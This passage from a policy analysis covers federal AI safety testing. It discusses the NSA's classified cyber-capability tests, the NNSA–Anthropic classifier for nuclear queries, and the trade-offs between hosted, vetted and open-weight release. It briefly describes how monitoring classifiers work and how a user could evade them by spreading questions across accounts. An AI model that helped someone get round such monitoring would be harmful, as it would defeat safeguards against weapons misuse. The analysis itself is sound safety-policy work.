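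President Trump added a second programme on 2 June 2026. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), he told agencies to create classified tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning mainly their ability to hack computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The programme is voluntary, and the order does not authorise a licensing requirement.

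Officials finalised the tests by 3 August but didn't immediately explain what they would measure or how they would report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Reuters, 2026). At the end of that month, it was still unclear whether any company had submitted a model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models by it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models instead, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on the developers for money. That would take longer, but the objection is a good one for any test whose questions and pass mark are secret.

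The programme would miss a scientific model trained on government reports for two reasons. It covers hacking, whereas the main concerns about old technical reports lie in other subjects. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) also reports that the White House has told developers the programme will not include open-weight models. Excluding them is hard to justify on safety grounds. Nobody can recall published weights, so a month of testing before release is worth more for an open model. The Energy Department could arrange equivalent tests for its own models with CAISI or the national laboratories without a new order.

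### What only cleared officials can judge

For some subjects, the developer can't tell whether the model's answers are correct. In the pump example, a model might calculate an efficiency of 80%. An outsider can see that the answer is precise, but only the pump maker knows whether it is right and whether it matters. Similarly, a developer without a security clearance may be unable to tell a correct statement about nuclear weapons from a mistake that sounds right. It can't informally ask a cleared expert to check, because people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm what they read in public sources.

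In a secure setting, officials with the right knowledge can check a model's answers against the facts. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading model.

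The two organisations then built a classifier to sort conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and worrying ones. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year probing the models and then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that they could share with the company. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, which let it use the officials' judgement without learning their secrets. It tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts, because it couldn't share its users' conversations and NNSA couldn't share classified information. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels.

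The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Nearly three quarters of the test prompts must therefore have been worrying, whereas almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless, and a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4% could still have flagged none of them. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce nearly 40,000 false alarms.

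When Anthropic used the classifier on a share of real traffic, it raised some false alarms. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, but a later step correctly cleared them by summarising several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who hadn't known it was running. That is encouraging, though testers who write deliberately alarming prompts are easier to catch than a careful person trying to avoid notice.

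This arrangement would suit an agency with a sensitive collection. Cleared specialists could compare the model's answers before and after training and, without explaining why, tell the developer which subjects to leave out. However, the classifier works only on conversations Anthropic can see, so it would not help with an open model running on someone else's computer.

### Terms of access

An agency and a developer can make a trained model available in four main ways. These differ most in what anyone can still correct after release.

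| Terms | Who can use the model | What remains correctable | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government enclave | Approved staff on government computers | The model, its safeguards, each person's access and most stored answers | What staff have already learned |
| Vetted users of a hosted service | Outsiders whose identity and purpose someone has checked | The model, its safeguards and each person's access | Answers that users have saved |
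| Public service with monitoring | Almost anyone | The model, its safeguards and known accounts | Saved answers, and misuse that nobody noticed |
| Open weights | Anyone with a suitable computer | Future versions only | Every copy already downloaded |

**A government enclave** is a closed computer system on which the agency runs the model itself. It is the obvious choice for a model trained on restricted reports, and officials can check the logs when they learn of a new risk. But bridge engineers in state governments and universities get no benefit from the model.

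**Vetted access** lets some of those people in. The Genesis Mission order already calls for vetting outside users, and a company can also vary its safeguards by user. Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers that block certain answers, which helps legitimate researchers whose questions look alarming. Vetting works less well if other people can rebuild what the developer is protecting. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests whether leading coding agents can recreate specialised biological tools from limited published information. AISI expects the agents to get better at this, so vetting may protect a tool for only a few years.

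A public service can reach far more people, and the developer can still fix most of the problems it notices. Anthropic uses one set of classifiers to block worrying answers immediately and slower, more powerful ones to look for attempts to get around the blocks. The weakness is that the developer may not notice misuse. A user can spread harmless-looking questions over several accounts and combine the answers offline, much as several callers could piece together a company's phone list.

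Access to a hosted model can also end for reasons unrelated to safety. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model during an export-control dispute between the company and the administration. The administration later lifted the restrictions. The episode shows that access to a hosted model can be cut off in practice, but it also gives a laboratory a good reason to want weights that nobody can take away.

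**Open weights** offer that independence. A university can run the model on confidential data without sending them to a company, and can repeat an experiment years later with the same version. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has called open-source AI vital and wants the rest of the world to adopt American models. Outside researchers can also examine an open model more thoroughly than a hosted one. But if they find a dangerous ability, the developer can only publish a warning, which might help people who want to misuse it, and release a better version, which those people don't have to download. Export law generally doesn't restrict published weights, and filtering the training data beforehand helps only with the material the filter caught.

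As with the abandoned export rule on weights, there is less reason to hold back a model that is weaker than those people can already download. The developer should therefore run its tests on the best existing open models as well. This argument doesn't apply if the new model is better on the subject of concern, which is quite possible because it was trained on reports that other developers never cleaned or used.

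The Energy Department could reduce the risk by offering each scientific model as a hosted service for some months before publishing its weights. If testers traced a dangerous gain in capability to 500 of the million reports, the developer could retrain the model without them before anyone else had a copy. Users would get the open version later, and the hosted service would cost money to run. The department would also have to decide before testing which results would stop publication, because by the time the results arrive, partners will have announced the model and pressure to release it will be strong.
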